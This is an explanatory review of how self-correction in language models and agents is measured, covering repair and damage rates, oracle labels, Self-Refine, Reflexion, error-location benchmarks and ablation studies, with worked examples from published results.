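# Measuring Self-Correction in Language Models and Agents: Benchmarks, Baselines and Ablations

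## What counts as self-correction, and what is an ablation?

Self-correction means that a language model finds and repairs its own mistakes. The term also covers agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools and reading the results. Self-correction is appealing because a system that caught its own errors would need less checking by people. It is hard to measure because most procedures that prompt a model to correct itself also change several other things.

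*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates self-correction with a school maths problem given to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period. Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not come. Bags cost 2 dollars each, so she needs 12 bags and spends 24 dollars. GPT-3.5 subtracted the four absent guests, then also multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, and answered 18 dollars. The researchers sent a second message asking the model to review its answer and find problems with it, then a third asking for an improved answer. The model then answered 24 dollars.

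The 18 dollars is a natural error, meaning one that the tested model made. A planted error is one that the experimenter inserts. The text in which the model re-examined its answer is a reflection, and the change from wrong to right is a repair. The same messages could also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for 5 dollars, spends 75 dollars in 30 days, but after the review it changed the answer to 37.50. Researchers therefore track a repair rate, the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, and a damage rate, the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong. The net gain is accuracy after revision minus accuracy before it.

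The gift-bag reflection misidentifies the error. It cites the statement that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is exactly what the problem specifies, and doesn't mention the actual error, counting the absent guests twice. The final answer was still right, so a corrected answer is only weak evidence that a model located its error.

### Three settings

The gift-bag exchange is an example of the simplest setting, in which a model revises a finished answer in a new turn. Some experiments use two steps (answer, revise) and others use three (answer, critique, revise). *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses both, depending on the task. Either way, the experimenter can compare two complete answers, so repairs and damage are easy to count.

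A model can also change course before it answers. Reasoning models write out their working in a long trace, and sometimes abandon one line of reasoning for another. The standard early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for accurate and properly formatted output. Its developers reported an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to reconsider what it had already written. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often mark this behaviour. The experimenter has to work out from the trace whether there was an error and whether later text removed it, because there is no separate first answer to score.

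Self-correction inside the reasoning trace can leave less for a second turn to fix. On the open-ended part of BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark, Stav and colleagues found that critique and revision raised DeepSeek V3.1's score from 35.3 to 47.0 percent, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview's only from 80.9 to 82.3 percent. They suggest that the stronger model may already correct itself while reasoning, though it also had less room to improve. A small gain from a second turn therefore does not show that a model rarely corrects itself.

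The third setting is recovery, in which an agent removes an error, or its effects, through its own later steps in a task. The error is now in a database or an account, so rewriting some text will not remove it. The agent may also get no sign that it made a mistake. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, give the example of an agent that enables roaming on the wrong phone line and gets back a success message. They restored agents to the point just after such errors and let them carry on. Some agents then finished the task without fixing the error. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

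Dokme and colleagues call the errors they study natural because nobody inserted them, but most of the agents they tested took over from a history that another model had produced. This makes the comparison fair, because every agent faces the same error from the same state. Strictly, though, it tests how well most of the agents correct another model's errors rather than their own.

### Where the feedback comes from

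The message that GPT-3.5 received about the gift bags carried no information about whether 18 dollars was right, since the correct yogurt answer drew the same message. Huang and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction, meaning that the model revises using only its own capabilities. The alternative is external feedback, which *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) traces to other trained models, tools such as code interpreters, knowledge sources such as Wikipedia, and evaluation metrics. A person's comment also counts. The distinction matters because external feedback, such as a failing test, may identify the mistake for the model. As Stav and colleagues point out, an improvement with external feedback does not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

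One kind of outside information is the oracle label, which is the known correct answer used inside the procedure to decide which answers to revise or when to stop. If the researchers had checked the answer key first and asked for a review only when the answer was wrong, the yogurt answer would have stayed at 75 dollars. Under this rule, a review can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so the net gain cannot fall below zero however badly the model reviews its work. The model can also take the request for a review as a hint that its answer is wrong, and on a question with two options that hint reveals the correct answer. Huang and colleagues also object that anyone who already has the correct answers has little reason to ask the model.

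### How Self-Refine and Reflexion work

Self-Refine, the procedure that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, introduced, uses one model in three roles with no extra training. Write $M$ for the model, $x$ for the task, $y_t$ for the draft at round $t$ and $f_t$ for the feedback on it. Each role has its own prompt $p$:

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}}, x)$$

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{fb}}, x, y_t)$$

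$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}}, x, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t)$$

The model writes a draft, criticises it, then rewrites it with all earlier drafts and criticisms in its context. This repeats for a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or until the feedback contains a stop signal. The prompts include worked examples of criticism that is specific and suggests an action. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop, for instance, the feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2.

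With GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, Self-Refine improved scores by about 20 points on average over seven tasks, most of which involved style, wording or code quality. It improved maths scores by at most 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the critique step, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94 percent of the maths items was that everything looked good. When the critique misses an error, the model has little basis for correcting it.

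*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) presents a method built for repeated attempts at a task. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator judges the attempt. If the evaluator judges that it failed, a model reads the record of the attempt and writes a reflection on what went wrong. The reflection goes into a memory that usually holds one to three such notes, and the actor starts again from the beginning with those notes in its prompt.

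One example in Reflexion takes place in a text-based household simulation, where the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first trial, it found the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but carried it to desk 2 and couldn't turn on the lamp because it wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent concluded that it should have looked for the lamp first, and recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second trial, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp. The reflection may have helped by correcting the plan or simply by preserving the lamp's location, and the successful retry is consistent with both explanations. The environment was reset between trials, so the agent had no consequences to undo, and Reflexion therefore tests learning between attempts more than it tests recovery.

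Whether Reflexion counts as intrinsic depends on the evaluator. For questions answered from Wikipedia, Shinn and colleagues graded each attempt against the correct answer, which is an oracle label. For household tasks, they used either a model's judgement or a simple rule that flagged an agent that kept repeating itself or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote its own unit tests, which are small checks that run a program on sample inputs, and a computer ran them. The programming case is partly intrinsic. The test results come from outside the model, but the model decided what the correct outputs should be, so an incorrect program can pass if the tests are wrong.

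### Robustness is a different property

A model reasons robustly when its answer stays the same despite a disturbance, such as an irrelevant sentence in the question or a challenge from the user. The usual test is to change the input and see how the output changes, which *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes as counterfactual analysis. Self-correction, by contrast, requires the model to make an error and then correct it.

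Neither property implies the other. In another example from Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that three cities had 260 sheep in total. When asked to find problems with its answer, it apologised for its mistake, repeated the same calculation and got 260 again. The answer was robust, but there was no error to correct. A wrong answer can also survive a review, in which case robustness preserves the error. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo kept their first answers more often than GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 did. Huang and colleagues attribute this to greater confidence or less sensitivity to the review prompt, neither of which is the same as the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

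Conversely, a model that makes an error at every distraction is fragile, but it could still be good at self-correction if it fixes most of those errors before it answers. Frequent revision also doesn't show that a model corrects itself well. In Codenames, a word-association game, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

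The two properties are easy to confuse in experiments with planted errors. If an experimenter inserts a false line into a trace and the final answer is still correct, the model may have found and fixed the line, or it may never have relied on it. Only the first is self-correction, and the final answer alone is not enough to determine which happened.

### Benchmarks, baselines and ablations

Raji and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The gift-bag problem comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems scored by the percentage of correct answers. A baseline is the simpler method that a new one has to beat. The obvious baseline for a revision procedure is the model's first answer, but this comparison favours the procedure, which gets several calls to the model while the baseline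 gets one.

Self-consistency is a harder baseline to beat. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many separate solutions to the same problem and took the most common final answer. If five attempts at the gift-bag problem gave 24, 18, 24, 12 and 24 dollars, the method would return 24. The model makes each attempt without seeing the others and does not criticise or rewrite any of them, so Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, do not count the method as self-correction. With 40 samples per problem, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on GSM8K. It needs answers that a program can match and count, so it suits arithmetic better than essays. When self-consistency gets the same budget of tokens, calls or attempts as the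 method under test, it serves as a compute-matched baseline.

In an ablation, the experimenter removes or replaces one component of a method, keeps everything else fixed and measures again. Raji and colleagues credit the name to Allen Newell, who borrowed it in 1975 from similar studies in biology. The practice is now routine. Abramovich and Chechik (2025) found in *AblationBench* that nearly half of the 2023 to 2025 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had at least one review that mentioned ablations. Of 230 ablations they collected from published papers, 41 percent removed a component and 59 percent modified one.

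Shinn and colleagues ran a removal ablation on Reflexion, using GPT-4 and 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust:

| Version | Self-written tests | Written reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | no | no | 30 of 50 |
| Reflection only | no | yes | 26 of 50 |
| Tests only | yes | no | 30 of 50 |
| Full Reflexion | yes | yes | 34 of 50 |

The results suggest that the two components help only in combination and that reflection without tests does harm. But the whole gain is four problems, which is weak evidence of how the components interact. Removing the reflection also removes a model call and a block of text from the next prompt, so the table cannot show that the content of the reflection caused the improvement.

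Replacing a component comes closer to answering that question. Madaan and colleagues replaced Self-Refine's specific feedback with generic advice and, in a separate test, removed the feedback. Using ChatGPT, Self-Refine made 27.5 percent of programs faster with specific feedback, 26.0 percent with generic advice and 24.8 percent with no feedback. Generic advice kept 1.2 of the 2.7 points that specific feedback added. A stricter test would use placebo feedback, which has the form of real feedback but not its task-relevant content. Generic advice such as "Improve the efficiency of the code" is not quite a placebo, because it still gives the model a goal.

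### Rival explanations of a gain

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) objected that authors too often propose many changes without proper ablations, when sometimes only one of them produced the improvement. Self-correction research is prone to this problem because adding what looks like a single critique step changes several things at once. In the gift-bag exchange, one call to the model became three. The model worked the sum again under an instruction implying that something was wrong, and the last message repeated the request for a single number in a fixed format. GPT-3.5 was also running at a setting that lets the same question produce different answers on different tries, so a fresh attempt might have given 24 dollars without any review.

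A gain on a benchmark can come from any of the following, or from several together:

- The model generates more tokens. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Self-Refine itself as a way to let a model "think twice (or more)", and longer working may help whether or not any of it is criticism.
- The model gets another attempt. Some second tries succeed where the first failed, just as some second throws of a die do.
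- Correct answers leak into the procedure, through an oracle label that protects right answers from revision or tells the model which ones are wrong.
- The critique prompt restates the task, or states a requirement that the first prompt left out. The same words in the first prompt might have done as well.
- The mere form of the prompt moves the model. A message that looks like feedback may lead it to change its answer whatever the message contains.
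- The model gets another chance to format its answer. If the first response held the right number in a form that the scoring program could not read, a tidier second response counts as a repair although the reasoning never changed.
- The scoring is at fault in some other way, for example because a model acting as judge prefers longer or more polished text.

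## Which numbers show whether a model corrected itself?

A revision can make a wrong answer right, leave it wrong, make a right answer wrong, or leave it right. Stav and colleagues report the share of each outcome, so a reader can work out the repair and damage rates behind a change in accuracy. The table gives their results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 400 multiple-choice questions from BBEH and 234 SAT problems. In a SAT (Boolean satisfiability) problem, the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds.

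| Outcome of the revision | BBEH, multiple choice | SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 12.75% (51) | 17.9% (42) |
| Right to wrong | 13.25% (53) | 0% (0) |
| Right both times | 21.75% (87) | 75.6% (177) |
| Wrong both times | 52.25% (209) | 6.4% (15) |
| Accuracy before | 35.0% | 75.6% |
| Accuracy after | 34.5% | 93.6% |

On BBEH, revision changed 26 percent of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell by only half a point. That drop amounts to two questions and could easily be chance.

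The percentages in the table are shares of all questions. The repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrected, and the damage rate is the share of initially right answers that it made wrong. On BBEH, Haiku started with 260 wrong answers and corrected 51, a repair rate of 19.6 percent. It started with 140 right answers and changed 53 to wrong ones, a damage rate of 37.9 percent. On SAT, it corrected 42 of 57 wrong answers, a repair rate of 73.7 percent, and made none of its right answers wrong.

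### From two rates to a net gain

Write $a$ for initial accuracy, $r$ for the repair rate and $d$ for the damage rate. A share $1-a$ of the items start out wrong, and revision puts a fraction $r$ of those right. A share $a$ start out right, and revision spoils a fraction $d$ of those. So

$$\text{net gain} = (1-a)\,r - a\,d$$

For Haiku on BBEH, this is 0.65 × 0.196 − 0.35 × 0.379 = 0.1275 − 0.1325 = −0.005, the loss of half a point.

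The net gain is positive only when the initial accuracy $a$ is below $r/(r+d)$. At Haiku's rates, the break-even accuracy is 34.1 percent, and Haiku started just above it, so its accuracy fell. On the same questions, DeepSeek V3.1 repaired a smaller share of its wrong answers (11.5 percent), but it damaged only 8.3 percent of its right ones and gained 3.75 points. Ranking the two models by repair rate alone would put them in the wrong order.

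The formula also shows why revision gets riskier as models improve. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using a repair rate of 43.9 percent and a damage rate of 6.7 percent, both measured on a puzzle about people swapping objects. At those rates, a model that starts at 50 percent accuracy rises to 68.6 percent, but one that starts at 99 percent falls to 92.8 percent, because almost all its answers are already correct and revision can only spoil them.

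A repair rate also needs to be compared with the rate from random guessing. On four-option questions, a model that discarded its answer and picked at random would repair 25 percent of its wrong answers and damage 75 percent of its right ones. Its repair rate would be higher than Haiku's, even though it would not have corrected anything in the ordinary sense.

### Revising only the doubtful answers

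One way to limit the damage is to revise only when the model seems unsure. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, extend the formula to this case. A confidence signal flags an answer when it falls below some threshold, and the model's revision replaces only flagged answers. Let $h$ be the share of wrong answers that the signal flags and $f$ the share of right answers that it flags. Then

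$$\text{net gain} = (1-a)\,h\,r - a\,f\,d$$

where $r$ and $d$ are now the repair and damage rates among flagged answers. These can differ from the overall rates, since the answers a model doubts may be easier or harder to fix than the rest. If the signal flags everything, $h$ and $f$ are both 1 and the formula reduces to the simpler one.

A signal that works no better than chance flags right and wrong answers equally often. If the flagged answers are otherwise typical, it shrinks whatever gain or loss constant revision would have produced, but it can't turn a loss into a gain. A signal better than chance has $h$ greater than $f$, and that still may not be enough. The net gain is positive only if

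$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{a\,d}{(1-a)\,r}$$

A signal that flags 60 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones has an $h/f$ of 3. At Haiku's BBEH rates, the right-hand side is 1.04, and the signal would turn the small loss into a gain of 5 points. But in a synthetic case from Chen and colleagues, initial accuracy is 74 percent, the repair rate is 28 percent and the damage rate is 96 percent. The right-hand side is then 9.8, and using the same signal would lower accuracy by 9.8 points. Revising every answer would lower it by 64 points, so the signal helps, but leaving the answers alone would be better still.

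A stricter threshold helps only a little. The usual summary of a signal's quality is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a signal with an AUROC of 0.80 can gain at most 0.26 points in the same synthetic case. The best threshold flags only about 9 percent of the wrong answers and fewer than 1 percent of the right ones, so hardly any answers change.

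Chen and colleagues then measured real signals, such as the probability a model assigned to its own answer and the confidence it stated on a scale of 0 to 100. For each model and task, they calculated the AUROC that selective revision would need to gain one point, counting only items where a program could read both answers. Signals from their two smallest models, Qwen3.5 with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, were below the required AUROC on all three benchmarks. On ARC, a set of science questions, the smaller model's best signal had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the required 0.84.

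Some signals from the models with 4 to 12 billion parameters were good enough, but these models' revisions changed so few answers that even perfect selection would have beaten the better of always revising and never revising by at most about 3.6 points. The one promising case was the 9-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, where a rule fixed in advance gained half a point on held-out questions. All these models ran without a long reasoning trace, so the figures may not carry over to current reasoning models.

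### Detecting, locating and fixing an error

The selective formula separates noticing an error ($h$ and $f$) from repairing it ($r$). Researchers often split self-correction further into detecting (deciding that an answer contains an error), locating (naming the step where it goes wrong), and fixing (producing a correct answer once the error is known). A model that scores badly on self-correction could be failing at any of these, and each failure would need a different remedy.

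In a detection test, a model reads a finished response and judges whether it contains an error. The test set must include correct responses, or a model could score 100 percent by flagging everything. Researchers report recall, the share of wrong responses that the model flags, and precision, the share of flagged responses that are wrong. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is low if either is low.

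Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, built ReaLMistake, an error-detection benchmark, from 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The models made the errors naturally while writing maths problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence and deciding whether questions were answerable. Fourteen experts spent about 90 hours labelling the responses. When GPT-4 judged its own responses, it caught 48 percent of the errors in the maths problems, 7 percent in the fact checks and 12 percent in the answerability task. When it flagged an error, it was usually right, with precision between 80 and 100 percent. Human experts averaged an F1 of 95.7.

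Low recall limits how much a model can correct itself. If GPT-4 had revised only the fact checks it flagged, it could have repaired at most 7 percent of the wrong ones, however well it rewrote them. Llama 2 70B flagged at least 75 percent of GPT-4's errors on every task, but its precision on the fact checks was 62 percent, about the same as the share of responses that were wrong. Across the 12 models tested, recall was 16 to 27 percent higher on average when the prompt listed the "error" option first, though the order affected the strongest models less.

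These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024. An updated version of *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tests newer models on a different task, detecting planted errors in chains of reasoning about images. The six models, which include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three small open models, detected 70 to 94 percent of contradictions but only 30 to 68 percent of omissions. A contradiction appears in the text, whereas detecting an omission requires noticing that something is missing.

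A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, as GPT-3.5 did when it reached 24 dollars for the gift bags after criticising the wrong thing. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) therefore uses two scores. One records whether the model correctly calls a solution flawed, and the other records whether the error it names matches the one a human expert named.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Tests of whether a model can locate an error need traces in which the first wrong step is marked. Tyen and colleagues built BIG-Bench Mistake from 2,186 traces by PaLM 2, a Google model, on five kinds of puzzle. At least three people labelled each trace for four of the puzzles, and a program did most of the labelling for the fifth. In one trace, the model sorts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically. It leaves out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step but puts it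 back in the right place in the final answer, so the trace contains an error even though the answer is correct.

The annotators stopped at the first wrong step because it is unclear whether later steps should count as correct. If a solution wrongly derives *x* = 2, the algebra that follows may be valid but still not help solve the problem.

A model gets credit on BIG-Bench Mistake only if it identifies the exact step containing the mistake, or correctly reports that there is none. GPT-4 had the best overall result in 2023, at 52.9 percent. Prompting models to check each step separately produced more false alarms on traces without mistakes, probably because each extra check is another chance to flag a correct step.

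Reasoning models have since done much better. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 found the right step in 64 percent of word-sorting traces and in 83 to 92 percent of traces on the other four puzzles. The paper compares this with 17 to 62 percent for GPT-4, which somewhat overstates the progress, because those figures match the ones Tyen and colleagues got by showing GPT-4 the whole trace at once. With a step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 had reached 91 percent on the object-swapping puzzle. Still, o3 beats GPT-4's best result from any of the three prompts on all five puzzles.

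*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test built from 3,400 solutions to maths problems, ranging from school exercises to Olympiad questions. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, so the errors are natural. In one solution, a model looking for an angle with the same cosine as 568° correctly reduces it to 208°, then claims that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), when it equals −cos(180° − θ). The benchmark labels that step as the error.

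People with doctoral-level training in maths labelled the solutions, and a solution stayed in the set only if three of them agreed on where the error was. About 30 percent of solutions failed this requirement. Dropping them makes the labels more reliable but may also remove some of the errors that are hardest to locate.

The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions (where the model must identify the step with the error) and one on correct solutions. A model that approves everything gets 100 percent on the correct solutions and zero on the flawed ones, so its score is zero. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and OpenAI's o1-mini 87.9.

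ProcessBench also shows that a correct final answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5 percent contained a wrong step on the school problems of GSM8K, compared with 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Counting repairs by final answers therefore misses many errors that did not affect the final answer.

Two scores called F1 may not be comparable. *VeryTrace* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.899 for a specialised checker on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, calculated from the precision and recall of error detection. For o1-mini's F1 of 93.2 on the same part, the model also had to identify the step that contained the error. For agents, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) scores detection and location separately, measuring detection on all runs and location only on the runs that failed.

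Locating an error is harder than detecting one, partly because an error can look reasonable when it first appears. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most step-by-step checkers test only whether each step follows from the ones before it. Such a checker may accept the faulty step and then flag a later one where the consequences become visible. The paper proves that no checker limited to this backward-looking evidence can always find the earliest point at which a trace stops being coherent. Its method also tests whether each step supports the next. If a model trying to correct itself rewrites from the later step, it keeps the original mistake.

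### Can a model fix an error it has been shown?

To test fixing mistakes separately from finding them, Tyen and colleagues supplied the true location of each trace's first mistake. They cut the trace just before that step and had PaLM 2 rewrite the step, with more randomness, until it differed from the original or eight tries had passed. The model then completed the trace. They left traces without a mistake unchanged. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen location.

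| Puzzle | Repair rate, true location | Repair rate, random location | Damage rate, true location | Damage rate, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Bracket matching | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

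Knowing the location raised the repair rate by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5. On the swapped objects, the control, which restarted from a random point, repaired 20.4 percent of the wrong answers, so nearly half of the 43.9 percent might come from trying again. The damage rates are rough because four of the puzzles had only 45 traces with right answers.

Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck, and Kamoi and colleagues reach a similar view in their survey. The table only partly supports this. Even when PaLM 2 was given the true location of the mistake, between 56 and 82 percent of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so it was also weak at fixing mistakes, at least with a single rewrite and no explanation of the error.

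Tyen and colleagues tested how accurate the location needs to be by mixing true and false locations in different proportions. On most puzzles, the repair rate exceeded the damage rate once 60 to 70 percent of the locations were true. The location scores of o3 are now in or above that range on all five puzzles, but o3 may not gain from the procedure. The threshold reflects how PaLM 2 rewrites, and a model with high initial accuracy needs a repair rate well above its damage rate to gain.

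### Do weaker models repair more of their errors?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) reports that stronger models were worse at correcting themselves, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex problems from GSM8K, collected each model's wrong answers, and tested detection and intrinsic correction separately on those answers.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Wrong answers | Flagged as wrong | Repaired (95% interval) |
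|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5, or 16.7% (6–35%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43, or 29.1% (22–37%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45, or 26.8% (20–34%) |

The evidence for a paradox is weak. DeepSeek's repair rate is based on five repairs, and three more would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. The intervals overlap widely. Claude also doesn't fit the pattern, since it was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and repaired a slightly larger share of its errors.

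Li tested only wrong answers, so the study has no damage or false-alarm rates. Without them, we can't tell whether GPT-3.5 is good at detecting its errors or calls most solutions incorrect, including the right ones. By the net-gain formula, spoiling just 5 of its 470 right answers (about 1 percent) would cancel DeepSeek's gains from correction, while GPT-3.5 would have to spoil 45 of 332 (13.6 percent).

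Claude flagged 15 wrong answers in the detection test but repaired 43, so at least 28 of its repairs were to answers it had not flagged. It may simply have solved those problems again and got them right.

Li also reports that hints about the error's location hurt all three models, but in the study's counts, repairs fell for only two. They fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Claude, but rose from 5 to 8 for DeepSeek. The hints were each model's own guesses, and a drop after a wrong guess is compatible with the benefit that Tyen and colleagues found from giving models the true location.

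To explain the paradox, Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. On this account, GPT-3.5 mostly makes arithmetic slips, which it can catch when it rechecks its work, while DeepSeek tends to misread the problem or reason badly, and repeats the error when it rechecks. When Li had each model classify its own errors, calculation mistakes made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors and 22 percent of DeepSeek's.

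These labels only weakly support the explanation. No person checked them, and a model that misread a problem may not detect the misreading. They also seem to cover only some of DeepSeek's 30 errors, because no whole number out of 30 gives the reported 44 percent for misread problems, even after rounding. The explanation fails for Claude, which had the highest repair rate of the three models even though it put 63 percent of its errors in the two deeper categories, compared with 38 percent for GPT-3.5.

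A more basic difficulty is that each model faced a different set of errors. DeepSeek had already solved most of the problems, so those it missed were probably harder on average. Suppose every model repairs 30 percent of its errors on easier problems and 15 percent on harder ones. A weak model that misses 120 easier problems and 40 harder ones repairs 42 of its 160 errors, or 26 percent. A strong model that misses only the 40 harder ones repairs 6, or 15 percent. This gap is about as large as the one Li found, even though both models correct themselves equally well on each kind of problem.

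Newer models also show no consistent relationship between initial accuracy and repair rate. On SAT, repair rates computed from Stav and colleagues' outcome shares mostly rise with initial accuracy. Mistral Large, the least accurate of the five models, repaired 50 percent of its errors, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most accurate, repaired 100 percent, though it had only seven errors to repair. On the open-ended BBEH questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the lowest repair rate, 9 percent, against 14 to 24 percent for the others, but it had the second highest on the multiple-choice questions.

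Comparing two models only on problems that both got wrong would remove part of the difficulty, but their wrong solutions could still differ in kind. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by giving every model the same pool of answers to criticise and correct. Eight models, from Vicuna 7B to GPT-4, wrote the answers, 48.4 percent of which were right. Differences in repair rates therefore can't come from differences in the errors. However, the models are mostly correcting other models' mistakes, and a model that detects an error in another model's answer may still miss the same error in its own.

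## Do models improve their answers when nobody says which ones are wrong?

By 2023, several papers had reported large gains from revision. Huang and colleagues reran two of the procedures, Reflexion and a review-and-improve prompt called RCI, with and without the correct answers. They found gains only when the procedures used the correct answers.

After the first answer, each round added a review and a new answer, as in the gift-bag exchange, so two rounds took five model calls. The questions came from GSM8K (1,319 maths problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 five-option questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (100 questions that require combining several facts, which the models had to recall from memory). GPT-3.5 answered all of them. GPT-4 answered 200 random questions from each of the two larger sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

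| Model and benchmark | First answer | Up to two rounds, oracle labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

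Without labels showing which answers were wrong, no model improved on any benchmark. Some of the losses were small. GPT-3.5 dropped 1.2 points on GSM8K, or about 16 problems, and GPT-4-Turbo, which Huang and colleagues tested separately, got 3 fewer problems right out of 200. But Llama-2 70B fell from 62.0 to 36.5 percent on GSM8K.

### What the answer key contributes

Because oracle labels rule out damage, the net-gain formula reduces to $(1-a)\,r$.

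Labels marking which answers are wrong can hide how many right answers a model would otherwise change to wrong ones. On CommonSenseQA without labels, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of self-correction. The model must have lost at least about half of its right answers, since any wrong answers it fixed would have offset part of the fall. Huang and colleagues suggest that wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question, and that asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards one of them.

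Labels also make repairs easier by revealing that the last answer was wrong. Suppose a model has chosen the wrong option out of five and then guesses among the four it has not tried. It is right with probability 1/4. If it is wrong again, the label triggers a second round with three options left, so the chance of a repair within two rounds is

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{2}$$

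GPT-3.5 got 24.2 percent of the questions wrong at first. Guessing would correct half of these and raise accuracy from 75.8 to 87.9 percent. The reported accuracy is 89.7 percent, a difference of only about 22 questions out of 1,221. Guessing would therefore have produced almost all of GPT-3.5's gain without any reasoning, though this doesn't prove that the model was guessing. For GPT-4, guessing would have given 91.0 percent, well above the 85.5 percent it reached with oracle labels.

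The argument does not apply to GSM8K, whose questions have no answer options to eliminate. The rise there from 75.9 to 84.3 may come only from the extra attempts.

### First prompts that leave something out

Revision can also seem effective because the first prompt was poor. In CommonGen-Hard, a model must write a coherent text that uses all of 20 to 30 given words, and the score is the share of those words that appear. Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine raised this score from 44.0 to 67.0. They did not clearly state in the first prompt that every word had to appear, but in the feedback prompt they asked the model to identify the missing ones.

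When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and the original prompts, Self-Refine raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. They then added one sentence to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph that includes all the words. With that change, a single call scored 81.8, 20 points more than Self-Refine had with seven calls. Applying Self-Refine to these better first answers lowered the score to 75.1. The original gain therefore came at least partly from telling the model what the task was.

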